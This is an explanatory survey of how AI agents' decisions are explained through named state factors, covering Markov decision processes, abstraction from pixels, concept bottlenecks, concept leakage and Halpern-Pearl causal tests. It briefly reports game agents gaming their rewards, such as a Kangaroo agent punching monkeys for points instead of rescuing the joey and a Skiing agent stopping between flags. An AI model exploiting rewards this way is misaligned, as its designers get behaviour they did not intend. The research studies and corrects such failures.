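# Explaining AI Decisions Through Abstract State Factors Instead of Raw Inputs

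## States, policies and what counts as an explanation

An AI agent may receive thousands of sensor values, but people who explain its decisions usually describe its situation with a few named features. Researchers in explainable planning call such a feature a state factor, meaning one variable in the description of a state, such as the gap to the car ahead. A semantic state abstraction describes the state using factors that a person can name, each of which the system computes from many raw values. Causal methods of explanation treat these factors as possible causes of the agent's actions.

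When an automated car moves from the left lane to the right, its raw input consists of values it has not yet interpreted, such as camera pixels and laser range readings. A single colour image of 640 by 480 pixels holds 921,600 numbers. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-sentence explanation of such a lane change in a driving simulator: the car changed lanes because it was in the left lane, the estimated time to collision there was 2 seconds, and the right lane was empty. A passenger who asks about the manoeuvre gets something like that sentence rather than the pixels.

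This practice raises the questions of what makes the three-factor sentence a causal explanation of the lane change and what readers lose by getting it instead of the sensor record. Answering them requires some definitions.

### The Markov decision process

Most of this work models the agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent acts repeatedly and its actions have uncertain results. Nashed and colleagues write the MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, d, γ⟩ and illustrate it with a robot that moves over a small grid map and may break down before reaching one of four goals.

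- S is a finite set of states. The robot's state records its position (x from 1 to 9, y from 1 to 6), the time left until it fails (c, from 0 to 5) and the type of its location (t: normal, suitable for repairs, or dangerous).
- A is a finite set of actions: Up, Left, Right and Repair.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Going Left from (5,3) takes the robot to (4,3) with probability 0.6 and to (4,4) with probability 0.4.
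- R(s, a, s′) is the expected immediate reward. A breakdown beyond repair or a visit to a dangerous cell costs the robot 10, an ordinary move 1.
- d(s) is the probability of starting in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count against immediate ones.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, so that π(s) = a. The best policy maximises expected discounted reward from every state. If r(s, a) stands for the immediate reward of action a in state s, averaged over the states that the action may lead to, then the values V* of the best policy satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

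$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big)$$

The value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Once these values are known, the policy chooses an action in each state that attains this maximum.

The robot's state is factored, meaning that it assigns a value to every factor, ⟨f₁, …, f_N⟩, and each distinct assignment is a distinct state. Even here, the factors have only 24 possible values in total, but these combine into 972 states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of factors, as the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes. Factors also let a designer specify an action by the few features it affects instead of by its effect on whole states. Some authors use the term "factored MDP" more strictly. In *Robust Machine Learning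 by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), for instance, it means a process that also comes with a graph of which variables depend on which, with no superfluous edges.

In an MDP, the agent is assumed to know exactly which state it is in. The MDP does not include the pixels from which a car works that out. An abstraction map g connects pixels to states. It is a function from a raw state x to an abstract state s = g(x), and it is many-to-one, so many different images map to the same abstract state, such as "right lane empty".

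Dean and Givan gave an exact condition under which a planner can ignore the discarded differences between states. They divide the states of an MDP into blocks and call the division homogeneous if, for any given action, all states in a block have the same probability of leading to each other block. If the states in each block also have the same reward, a planner can solve the smaller process made of blocks and use the solution in the original one. These blocks may not correspond to any phrase in any language. A factor that everyone understands, such as "the lane is empty", may also fail the condition, because the same action can lead to different states on ice than on a dry road.

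### Interventions and causal models

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, in fact or in a model, to see what changes. When the robot is at (5,2), a normal cell, with four time steps left before it fails, its policy picks Up. If only the location type is changed, from "normal" to "suitable for repairs", the policy picks Repair. The location type was therefore a cause of going Up. The robot will never encounter this changed state, because its map has no repair point at (5,2), but the policy still assigns an action to it.

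A structural causal model makes such tests systematic. It has three components, ⟨U, V, M⟩. U, the context, contains variables that the analyst keeps fixed and does not count as causes. The standard example is oxygen in a house fire, which the fire needs but investigators would not call its cause. V contains the variables that may be causes, together with the event to be explained. M is a set of equations for how the variables in V depend on the others.

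For questions about state factors, Nashed and colleagues put the rewards, transition probabilities, start distribution and discount factor into the context. V then contains the factors, the states and the action choices. The equations determine the state from the factor values and the action from the state. The policy stays constant, so an analyst can ask what it would have done in another state, but cannot use the model to ask how different factor values would have produced a different policy.

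They describe the assignment of variables to U and V as a design choice, and that choice limits what the analysis can identify as a cause. The right lane being empty can count as a cause because someone made it a variable, whereas pixels can't because the model doesn't include them. The analysis therefore can't rule out that pixels had some influence that the factors miss.

So the lane-change sentence is a causal explanation if intervening on the cited factors changes what the policy does. The word "because" does not show that a sentence meets this test. When Nashed and colleagues compared explanation methods in a study with human readers, they used the same "because" template for all of them, including methods that are not presented as causal. One heuristic method produced the sentence that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. Although the method had the same factors to choose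 from, it left out the approaching collision and the free lane, which a reader would need to make sense of the move. Often a factor makes a difference only if others change with it, and scoring methods such as Mean RESP, which Nashed and colleagues propose, are designed to handle such cases.

Explanations of this kind can show why the agent chose an action, but not why that action led to a particular outcome. If the robot goes Left from (5,3) and ends up in (4,4), the model can be used to explain why it chose Left, but it landed in (4,4) by chance. A second family of counterfactuals keeps the state fixed and changes the rewards or transition probabilities. These give reasons about how the world works ("this goal has a higher reward"), while state factors give reasons about the present situation ("this lane is empty").

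### Fact and foil

A why-question usually implies a contrast. Nashed and colleagues describe a passenger whose car has been stopped behind a truck for a long time. She may wonder whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, looking for a chance to pass it, or broken. What she observes differs from what she expected, and an explanation helps if it addresses that difference.

In the question "why a and not a′?", the action a that the agent took is usually called the fact, and the action a′ that the asker had in mind is called the foil. Different foils can call for different answers. An explanation of why the car changed lanes instead of carrying on should presumably include the 2 seconds to collision, while an explanation of why it changed lanes instead of braking should include the empty right lane.

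Nashed and colleagues draw on work by the AI researcher Tim Miller to divide explanation into four steps: determine the fact and the foil, find the causes, select which to report, and put them into a form people can understand. Their own methods deal mainly with finding causes. The researchers assume that another part of the system has already identified the question, and they take the wording from phrases assigned in advance to each factor and value.

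In their notation, the event to explain is φ = ⟨[π(s) = a], [π(s) = a′]⟩ = ⟨True, False⟩, meaning that the policy picks a in state s and does not pick a′. They concede that this is somewhat redundant for a policy that always picks exactly one action, since doing a already rules out a′. For such a policy, a test of whether the agent would still have done a ignores the foil, a′. Answering the contrastive question properly requires looking for changes that would have led to a′ in particular.

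### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Even an explanation that answers the right question can be convincing but inaccurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, separates two properties that authors often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports the reasoning that produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the system reached it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for that judge.

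Usefulness is how much an explanation helps its reader to predict, judge, correct or work with the agent. It depends on the reader, since a driver deciding whether to take the wheel needs something different from a passenger in the back seat. A useful explanation need not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which explanations help users but have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The system highlights parts of a text as the reasons for its answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the system when it is right and do better at their task.

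Explanations that are faithful but not useful are easier to produce. A complete printout of the car's pixel values and network weights would leave out nothing about the lane change, but it wouldn't help a passenger.

A faithful explanation also doesn't have to be true of the road. Suppose the abstraction map misses a motorcycle and labels the right lane as empty. The explanation "The right lane was empty" is then false about the traffic but faithful to the decision, and it would be very useful to an accident investigator.

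Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation approximates the reasoning behind a decision and so loses information, which means the two will always diverge on some input. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This suits explanations based on state factors, which omit information on purpose. Measuring the degree of faithfulness is harder, and they hold that human judgments don't help, because people can only report what convinces them.

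### Three relations between an agent and its factors

How much there is to worry about depends on whether the agent used the factors at all.

**The agent decides over the factors.** A planner is a simple example. Its policy takes the abstract state as input, a = π(g(x)), so researchers can intervene by changing a factor's value and running the policy again. The simulated car fits this case because its policy came from an MDP that the researchers had solved in advance. Nashed and colleagues consider such agents distinctly well suited to explanation because their models already contain the key variables explicitly. A neural network also fits if its inputs are factors. The same researchers trained one on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with eight state factors, and tested the network's own inputs as causes.

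**The agent learns to decide through the factors.** The designer builds a bottleneck into the network, a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass before the decision. The formula is still a = π(g(x)), but training produces g, so the value labelled "right lane empty" may not represent exactly that. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that.

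**The explainer applies the factors afterwards.** The agent acts on raw input, a = π(x), and the explainer supplies g separately. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes this use of abstraction from that of earlier methods, which built an abstract MDP for a learning agent to use, usually before or during learning. The 2019 method summarises the transitions that occur under a finished policy as a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choice of action.

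When factors are applied only afterwards, two raw inputs can have the same abstract state, g(x₁) = g(x₂), but lead to different actions, π(x₁) ≠ π(x₂). The factors then cannot explain why the agent acted differently. Interventions are also ambiguous, because setting the right lane to "occupied" does not determine which of many possible images of an occupied lane the network should receive, and the network may respond differently to each.

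### Origins of the approach

Explanation over factors grew out of decision support. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) wrote for power-plant operators, who must absorb a lot of information in an emergency and quickly find the source of the trouble. Part of their work was selecting relevant variables. According to Nashed and colleagues, the version published in 2009 did this by changing the values of state factors and measuring how much the value function changed. This is close to an intervention, but a change in value is the wrong measure for a causal claim about the agent's choice, since a factor can make a situation much worse without changing what the agent does.

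*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) explains a policy by filling in general-purpose text templates and looks for the smallest set of them that completely justifies the policy. The explanations are based on how often the policy is expected to reach states with very high or very low rewards. Khan and colleagues tried the method on course advice for undergraduates and on a system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands.

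Structural causal models entered the field around 2020, when Madumal and co-authors used them to explain reinforcement-learning agents, which learn a policy by trial and error. Their method learned the model's equations during training but needed someone to supply the causal graph beforehand. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), by Nashed, Goldman and the same two co-authors as on the 2025 paper, derived the graph from the decision process itself. Of the seven earlier methods in its comparison, three could cite state factors as reasons, and only Madumal's did so using a causal model.

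## How raw inputs become named state factors

The methods described so far start from existing factors, because the researchers wrote the agent's decision process in terms of them. But a car on a real road has to compute "the right lane is empty" from camera pixels and laser ranges. This computation, the abstraction map g, usually runs in several steps, each of which discards information and can introduce an error that is not visible in the finished factor.

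### The steps from pixels to a time to collision

The pipeline begins with a detector, which takes an image or a cloud of laser returns and produces a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a size. This reduces hundreds of thousands of values to perhaps a dozen objects with a few numbers each. The list leaves out textures, reflections and anything outside the detector's classes. The detector can also miss an object, give one the wrong class, or report one that isn't there.

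Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari agents that follow much the same steps. They say a list of objects doesn't cover Ms. Pac-Man, because the player has to find a way through a maze, which is not one of the objects.

A detector processes each frame separately, so a tracker links the objects across frames and estimates how they move. The tracker smooths out peculiarities of single frames, but it can also swap the identities of two cars or keep reporting a car that has left. Robots that move things have a related problem, because their own actions make their record of the scene outdated. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a system that predicts how a planned manipulation will change the scene and then updates the affected part of its record, so that the next instruction starts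 from the current state.

Next, the system groups objects, for example into "vehicles in the left lane". A car straddling the lane marking has to go into one group or the other. The system often keeps only the nearest vehicle, discarding its identity and everything behind it, but a fast car further back may matter more than the slow one in front of it. Delfosse and colleagues kept only the four objects closest to the player in two games and the closest two in two others.

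The system can now compute attributes of single objects, such as speed, and relations between objects, such as the gap. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. If the car ahead is 24 metres away and the gap shrinks by 12 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. The gap and closing speed can't be recovered from this result alone, since a gap of 6 metres closing at 3 metres per second also gives 2 seconds.

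Computing state factors from raw inputs can magnify errors. Suppose the system estimates closing speed from two frames 0.1 seconds apart, between which the gap to the other car should shrink by 1.2 metres. If the detector misplaces that car by half a metre in the earlier frame, the measured change is 0.7 or 1.7 metres, and the estimated time to collision becomes 3.4 or 1.4 seconds. Averaging over more frames reduces the problem but makes the estimate slower to reflect sudden braking.

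Finally, the system discretises the values, because a planner with a finite number of states needs a finite number of them. If it rounds to whole seconds, 1.6 and 2.4 seconds both become the state 2, but 2.6 seconds becomes 3. In the example above, an error of half a metre changes the value from 2 to 3 or 1, and the policy may choose a different action for each.

Errors of this size don't always ruin an agent's performance. Delfosse and colleagues deleted 5% of detections at random and added noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to the remaining positions. Neural-network versions of their agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But the test measured game scores, and an agent can score well even when some of its factor values are wrong. Those errors limit how faithful an explanation based on the factors can be.

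Designers supply the functions that carry out these steps by writing them by hand, having a language model write them as short programs, or training a network on labelled examples.

### Functions written by experts

In *Deep Abstract Q-Networks*, Roderick, Grimm and Tellex (2018) gave an agent a hand-written abstraction map for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of rooms, keys and locked doors. The map converts each game screen into a few attributes: the agent's location, the number of keys it holds, the keys it has collected and the doors it has unlocked. A few true-or-false functions add interactions between these attributes, such as whether the agent is near a locked door while holding a key. The researchers kept the map coarse so that it would take little work to write.

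Their agent has two levels. The upper level plans over the abstract states, and each of its actions is a set of intended changes to the attributes, such as "key not collected" to "key collected". The lower level is a neural network that takes pixels as input. It receives a reward of 1 if it brings about the intended abstract state and 0 otherwise. This agent outperformed Deep Q-Networks, a standard method that learns from pixels alone, on Montezuma's Revenge and on Venture, another game with long mazes and rare rewards.

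Because of this split, the expert's factors can explain only the choices that the upper level makes over named attributes, such as going to the left room to fetch the key. They cannot explain why the agent jumped at a particular moment, because that depends on the pixel network.

An expert can also define what a factor means and leave its estimation to a network. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, did this for a simulated robot that looks for a goal in a building it has only partly seen. Each boundary between explored and unexplored space is an option, and a network looks at one panoramic image, with the relative positions of the goal and the boundary, to estimate three quantities for it:

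- P, the probability that exploring there will lead to the goal
- R_S, the expected cost if it does
- R_E, the expected cost of exploring and turning back if it doesn't

With D for the cost of travelling to the boundary, and Q′ for the cost of the best remaining option after a failure, the expected cost of choosing that boundary is

$$Q = D + P\,R_S + (1-P)\,(R_E + Q')$$

Suppose D = 5, R_S = 20, R_E = 10 and Q′ = 40. If the network estimates P at 0.8, the expected cost is 31. If it estimates P at 0.3, the expected cost rises to 46, and the robot may go elsewhere. "This corridor probably leads to the goal" is therefore a factor that the planner uses. It is a prediction about unseen space, so a person standing next to the robot can't check it at the time, as they could with "the right lane is empty".

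When an expert writes the functions by hand, anyone can read how a factor gets its value. But the expert has to foresee every factor the task needs, and some factors are very hard to write functions for. A programmer can compute the distance between two objects from their coordinates, but no one has a formula for determining from pixels whether a spatula is greasy.

### Predicates that a model writes

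A predicate is a true-or-false statement about one or more objects, such as On(block1, block2). Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, represent each predicate as a short Python program that can put questions to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. For a raw state x, the abstract state is the set of all predicates ψ that hold for the objects present:

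$$g(x) = \{(\psi, o_1, \dots, o_m) : \psi(o_1, \dots, o_m) \text{ holds in } x\}$$

Their program for Holding(block) combines code and perception. It first reads the position of the robot's fingers and returns "false" if the hand is open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the block and the robot and queries the vision-language model about whether the robot is holding that block. Other predicates use only the truth values of existing ones. For instance, OnPlate(block, plate) is true if the block sits on the plate or on another block for which OnPlate is true.

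Vision-language models get even simple questions wrong, particularly when the robot's arm hides the object. Liang and colleagues therefore print an identifying number on each object in the image and give the model the previous image, the previous action and the predicate's previous value. This helps, but the same image can then yield different factor values depending on what the robot has just done.

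The robot starts with motor skills such as picking and placing, but no description of when they work or what they change. It plans with the predicates it has, carries out the plans and records which skills succeeded. When progress stalls, the system prompts a vision-language model for new predicates in three ways. It can provide states where a skill succeeded and states where it failed, and request code that tells them apart. It can provide snapshots from before or after successful skills and request code that describes what changed. It can also request logical extensions of existing predicates.

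Many proposals are useless, and keeping them all would overfit the small amount of data. The system searches for a good subset, starting with the predicates that appear in the goals and adding one at a time. For each candidate set, it learns rules for when each skill applies, scores how accurately the rules classify the recorded successes and failures, and favours simpler sets. Once it has found enough successful plans, it switches to a score that also measures how efficiently the robot can plan.

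Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated robot environments. Each of five runs included 50 new tasks with more objects or harder goals than in training. The method solved nearly all of them, about as many as a planner with predicates designed by people. A restricted version could write predicates only from listed object features, and couldn't ask questions about images or build predicates on other predicates. It did well in the simplest environment but had trouble elsewhere. It couldn't reliably tell whether a jug was inside a coffee machine, and it failed to recognise which blocks were too heavy to lift.

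Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, extended the approach to worlds that change without the robot, where water heats up or dominoes fall after a delay. A language model again proposes predicates from recorded behaviour. The system starts from an empty set and adds predicates greedily to increase a score with three parts: how probable the recorded data are under the causal processes it has learned, how simple those processes are, and how few predicates the set contains. In symbols, it looks for the set Ψ that maximises

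$$p(\text{data} \mid L^*(\Psi)) \; p(L^*(\Psi)) \; p(\Psi)$$

where L*(Ψ) stands for the processes learned with that set. Refitting the processes for every subset would take too long, so the system fits them once with all the proposals and reuses the result.

After training on one or two tasks, each with a demonstration, the 2025 robot solved nearly all the new tasks in three simulated environments and over 80% in the other two. The 2024 method struggled with the same tasks even when researchers gave it all the predicates it needed, because it attributes every change to the robot's own actions and doesn't learn delays. So a planner with good factors can still struggle if it has the wrong account of how they affect each other. In a water-boiling environment, however, the 2025 robot learned that water spills when nothing is under the tap but not that it spills when the jug is already full.

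The invented predicates include FanFaces and NOT-IsImmovable. A reader can more or less understand them and can inspect the code behind them. But both systems keep predicates because they help the robot predict and plan, not because people would cite them as reasons.

A learned skill can also output predicates without using them to decide. Quartey trained robot skills that generate a movement and predict its symbolic effects at the same time. A planner can use those predictions to chain skills and notice failures, but the skill may not have chosen its movement because of them.

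### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck does guarantee that the decision passes through the layer of named concepts, though not that each value means only what its name says. The designer chooses the concepts, people or software label examples with the right values, and a network learns to compute them. Delfosse and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 2009 and credit Koh and co-authors with the first systematic study, in 2020. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines the design as a composition of two functions, an encoder from the input to the concepts and a head from the concepts to the output. For an agent this gives

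$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad a = f(\hat{c})$$

where ĉ is the list of predicted concept values. The head f never sees x.

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, give the usual training loss for such an agent:

$$L(\theta) = L^{RL}(\theta) + \lambda_C\, L^{C}(\theta)$$

The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights. L^RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the agent earns more reward. L^C measures how far predicted concepts are from their labels. It uses squared error for continuous concepts and, for categorical ones, cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct class. The weight λ_C sets how much concept errors count relative to worse actions. If it is small, the network can lower its total loss by letting its concepts drift away from their labels.

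A person can overwrite a concept by replacing its predicted value and running f again. This is an intervention in the sense of the previous section, carried out inside the network, so nobody has to invent an image of an occupied lane. In DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, Ye and colleagues found cases in which changing only the concept "door open" corrected the agent's action. They also corrupted the concepts at random, which lowered the reward, and then restored the true values one at a time. The reward rose as they restored more.

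### Performance and labels in game-playing agents

Delfosse and colleagues built Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which have two bottlenecks in a row. The first holds objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The second holds relations that fixed functions compute from the objects, such as distance and velocity. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. In Skiing, for example, one path through the tree sends the player right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

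People can guide these agents by removing concepts they consider irrelevant or by adding rewards based on the concepts. The table shows average scores over three training runs, and higher scores are better. The last column shows the scores of an unrestricted network that learned from pixels.

| Game | SCoBots without guidance | SCoBots with guidance | Pixel network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
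| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least on par with pixel networks in all nine games. This is roughly true of the unguided agents, but the guided agents did clearly worse in Boxing. The comparison also favours SCoBots, which received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, while the pixel networks had to learn from raw images. The pixel networks were also not at their best, since the same learning algorithm reached 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo on an older version of the games with a different training set-up. The table therefore shows that choosing actions from named factors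 can work well when an agent is given accurate object positions, but not how much performance it loses if it has to find the objects itself.

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) may offer part of an answer, as it presents SCoBots for Atari games with object-finding components that train without labels. Delfosse and colleagues report that performance drops when such components replace the game's memory only after training.

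The decision trees showed that the Pong agent was steering by the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball, which nobody had noticed before. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, so their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.6%. When the researchers hid the opponent, both SCoBots and pixel networks fell to the level of random play. Maps of which pixels mattered to the pixel networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles and had not revealed the problem. After the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and retrained them, the agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

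In Kangaroo, the agents collected points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue the young kangaroo. An added reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo led the guided agents to finish the level. Guidance can also teach the wrong behavior. In Skiing, the first attempt at guidance rewarded the player for being close to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them.

SCoBots need no labelling because the game's memory supplies the objects. Elsewhere, labelling is a serious burden, since an agent may pass through millions of states in training and the standard method needs concept labels for all of them. LICORICE, an algorithm by Ye and colleagues, reduces the number of labels by alternating between two phases. It trains g on a small set of labelled images, then freezes g and trains f to earn reward. The improved agent reaches new situations, which supply the images for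 the next round. LICORICE skips most frames because consecutive ones are nearly identical. It also trains several concept networks and requests labels for the images on which they disagree most. If three of five networks predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

LICORICE reached at least 99% of the maximum reward in all five environments, using 300 to 500 labels in the three simple ones, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. The standard method used 1 million to 15 million labels to do the same. Ye and colleagues define the maximum as the reward of an agent that receives the true concepts, so the percentages measure how much reward an agent loses by having to learn the concepts from images. They don't measure how much it loses by being restricted to those concepts.

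High reward also didn't require correct concepts, so reward alone can't show whether an agent's stated reasons are accurate. In Pong, LICORICE earned the full reward although 24% of its concept values were wrong. A simpler method that used all its labels on the first states it encountered earned 98% of the reward with 54% of its values wrong. Many of these errors may be near misses, since some Pong concepts have hundreds of possible values and the researchers counted only exact matches as correct.

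Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024, to label the concepts. With these labels, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid worlds, but less than 25% in the other three environments, where the concepts were exact positions or speeds. Current models may well do better.

### Leakage

Overwriting a concept works as intended only if the head uses the value as its name suggests. But the value can carry more information than the name does, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a car has the concept "right lane empty", with labels of 0 or 1. The encoder produces a value between 0 and 1, and the head has learned to change lanes if the value is above 0.9.

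| Situation | Label | Encoder's value | Rounded value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane empty, road dry | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | Change lanes |
| Lane empty, road wet | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | Stay |
| Lane occupied | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | Stay |

The concept reads as "right lane empty" in both of the first two rows, so it can't explain why the car acted differently. The head is using the value to detect whether the road is wet, although no concept has that name. If a supervisor overwrites 0.83 with the true label, 1, the car changes lanes on the wet road, which the network had learned to avoid, even though both values mean that the lane is empty.

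The training loss can encourage this. For an empty lane, the cross-entropy loss is −ln(0.97) ≈ 0.03 at a value of 0.97 and −ln(0.83) ≈ 0.19 at 0.83. With λ_C = 0.1, using 0.83 instead of 0.97 to mark a wet road adds about 0.016 to the total loss for each such image. If information about the wet road reduces the action loss by more than that, training will favour the leak.

The conditional mutual information I(ĉ; y | c) measures how much information the predicted value ĉ gives about the correct action y once the true label c is known. In the example, if dry and wet roads are equally common among empty lanes and the correct action depends on whether the road is wet, the encoder's value carries one bit of information about the action, while the rounded value carries none.

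Two papers from 2021 found leakage in practice. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that Margeloiu and colleagues showed leakage in joint training, where the designer trains g and f together and f's errors can reshape the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed it in sequential training, where the designer first trains g on the labels alone and then trains f on g's outputs. Sequential training does not reward g for hiding information, but g may be less certain about the lane in rain because rain blurs the image, and f can learn to use that uncertainty.

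The 2022 paper also constructs small datasets in which the concepts are uninformative about the target, yet a classifier given the concept probabilities still reaches high accuracy. It can do this because a probability that varies with the input carries rough information about the input, whatever the concept is called. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts account for the decisions.

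The obvious remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1, which removes the leak in the lane example. LICORICE does something similar for concepts with a fixed set of values, since f receives only the most probable value, and the reward never changes g directly. Its pole-balancing environment uses continuous concepts, which leave more room for leakage. Rounding also discards uncertainty that an agent may need. A car should probably treat a lane with a 0.55 probability of being empty differently from one with a 0.99 probability, and the 2022 paper includes a dataset in which a classifier needs the concepts' uncertainty to recognise one of the classes. Rounding doesn't prevent all leakage either, because ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and a jointly trained network can use unusual combinations to pass on information that no single concept represents.

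Adding the missing concept is often the better solution, but designers may not know what is missing. If the car had a concept for "road wet", the head would not need to read it from the lane. Some designers instead give the head an extra channel of unnamed values alongside the concepts, to reduce misuse of the named ones. With this channel, an explanation that cites only the named concepts is openly incomplete. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier multi-agent system with such an option, which they left out of SCoBots to keep them understandable.

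Researchers had not settled on a remedy by October 2026. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses information theory to quantify the problem, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still treats the design as having pitfalls to solve. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) disputes the name. One could object to it because a layer with few units can still carry a lot of information. A single value with three decimal places can distinguish a thousand cases.

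*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes benign leakage from the harmful effects of overwriting only some concepts. Leaked information can improve an agent's decisions when the list of concepts omits something important, as it did for the car on the wet road. Partial overwriting is risky because it can produce combinations of values that never occurred in training. Suppose the head has learned to recognise wet roads from two concepts that both drop to about 0.8. If a supervisor corrects one of them to 1 and leaves the other, the head may respond worse to this new pair than to the uncorrected values.

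## Computing which factors caused an action

After describing an agent's situation with named factors, an analyst must find which ones made a difference to a given action. One test is to change one factor at a time and see whether the action changes. This worked for the robot at (5,2), where changing only the location type changed the action from Up to Repair. The test fails when either of two factors would have been enough on its own to produce the action.

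Suppose a car's policy uses three yes-or-no factors. The car moves to the right lane if that lane is empty and either a collision is near or its exit is coming up. At the moment all three are true, so the car moves. If either the collision risk or the exit were absent, the other would still make the car move. Changing one factor at a time therefore identifies only the empty lane as a cause. A passenger told only that the car moved right because the right lane was empty would not learn why it changed lanes.

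Nashed and colleagues deal with such cases by changing some of the other factors first and then testing the factor of interest.

### A graph from factors to the action

Their causal model has three layers. The first has a variable for each factor, the second a variable for each state, and the third a variable for each combination of state and action. Three kinds of equation connect them:

$$f_i = f_i^{\,t}$$

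$$[s = s_j] = [f_1 = f_1^{\,j}] \wedge \dots \wedge [f_n = f_n^{\,j}]$$

$$[\pi(s) = a] = \pi_{sa} \wedge [s]$$

Square brackets enclose a statement that is true or false, and ∧ means "and". The first equation gives each factor its value at the current time t. In the second, the agent is in state s_j if every factor has the value that defines s_j. In the third, the agent takes action a if it is in state s and the policy assigns a to s, as represented by π_sa.

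For the repair robot, this makes 972 state variables and 3,888 combinations of state and action. They don't all have to be written out, because the policy is fixed and a factor can be set by editing the state and running the policy again. The graph has three layers whatever the structure of the underlying decision process, so the analysis can be exact as long as each factor has a finite number of values. In the short 2023 version of the method, Nashed and colleagues left the context empty instead of putting the rewards and transition probabilities there. Both versions give the same causes because the policy is fixed in each.

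The graph has no arrows between factors, so changing one doesn't change the others. If a car's factors include the gap, the closing speed and the time to collision, an analyst can halve the gap and keep the other two constant. Real traffic could not produce that combination, but the policy may still assign an action to it, and the method counts the result.

### Weak causes, actual causes and responsibility

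The definition of a cause comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Let X be a set of one or more factors with current values x, and let φ be the event that the agent takes the action it took. Then X = x is a weak cause of φ if it meets two conditions:

1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with values w, and a different assignment x′ for X, such that
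   - (a) setting X to x′ and W to w makes φ false, and
   - (b) φ stays true if X keeps its values x and any part of W changes to its values in w, even if an analyst holds some of the remaining variables at their actual values.

If φ(x, w) stands for the truth of φ under these settings, the core of the second condition is

$$\neg\varphi(x', w) \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(x, w') \ \text{ for every } W' \subseteq W$$

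where w′ contains the values that w gives to the variables in W′. W is the witness set. If it is empty, the definition reduces to the one-at-a-time test, or to its equivalent for a group of factors. Condition (b) is there because the changes to W might alter the action by themselves, in which case the analyst would learn nothing about X.

An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause. The responsibility of a cause depends on the size of its smallest witness set:

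$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}$$

In the car example, the empty lane needs no witness, so its responsibility is 1. The collision risk needs the exit as a witness, because the car still moves if the analyst removes only the exit but stays if the analyst also removes the collision risk. The collision risk therefore has a responsibility of 1/2, and so does the exit. All three factors are causes, so a passenger can learn what prompted the car to move.

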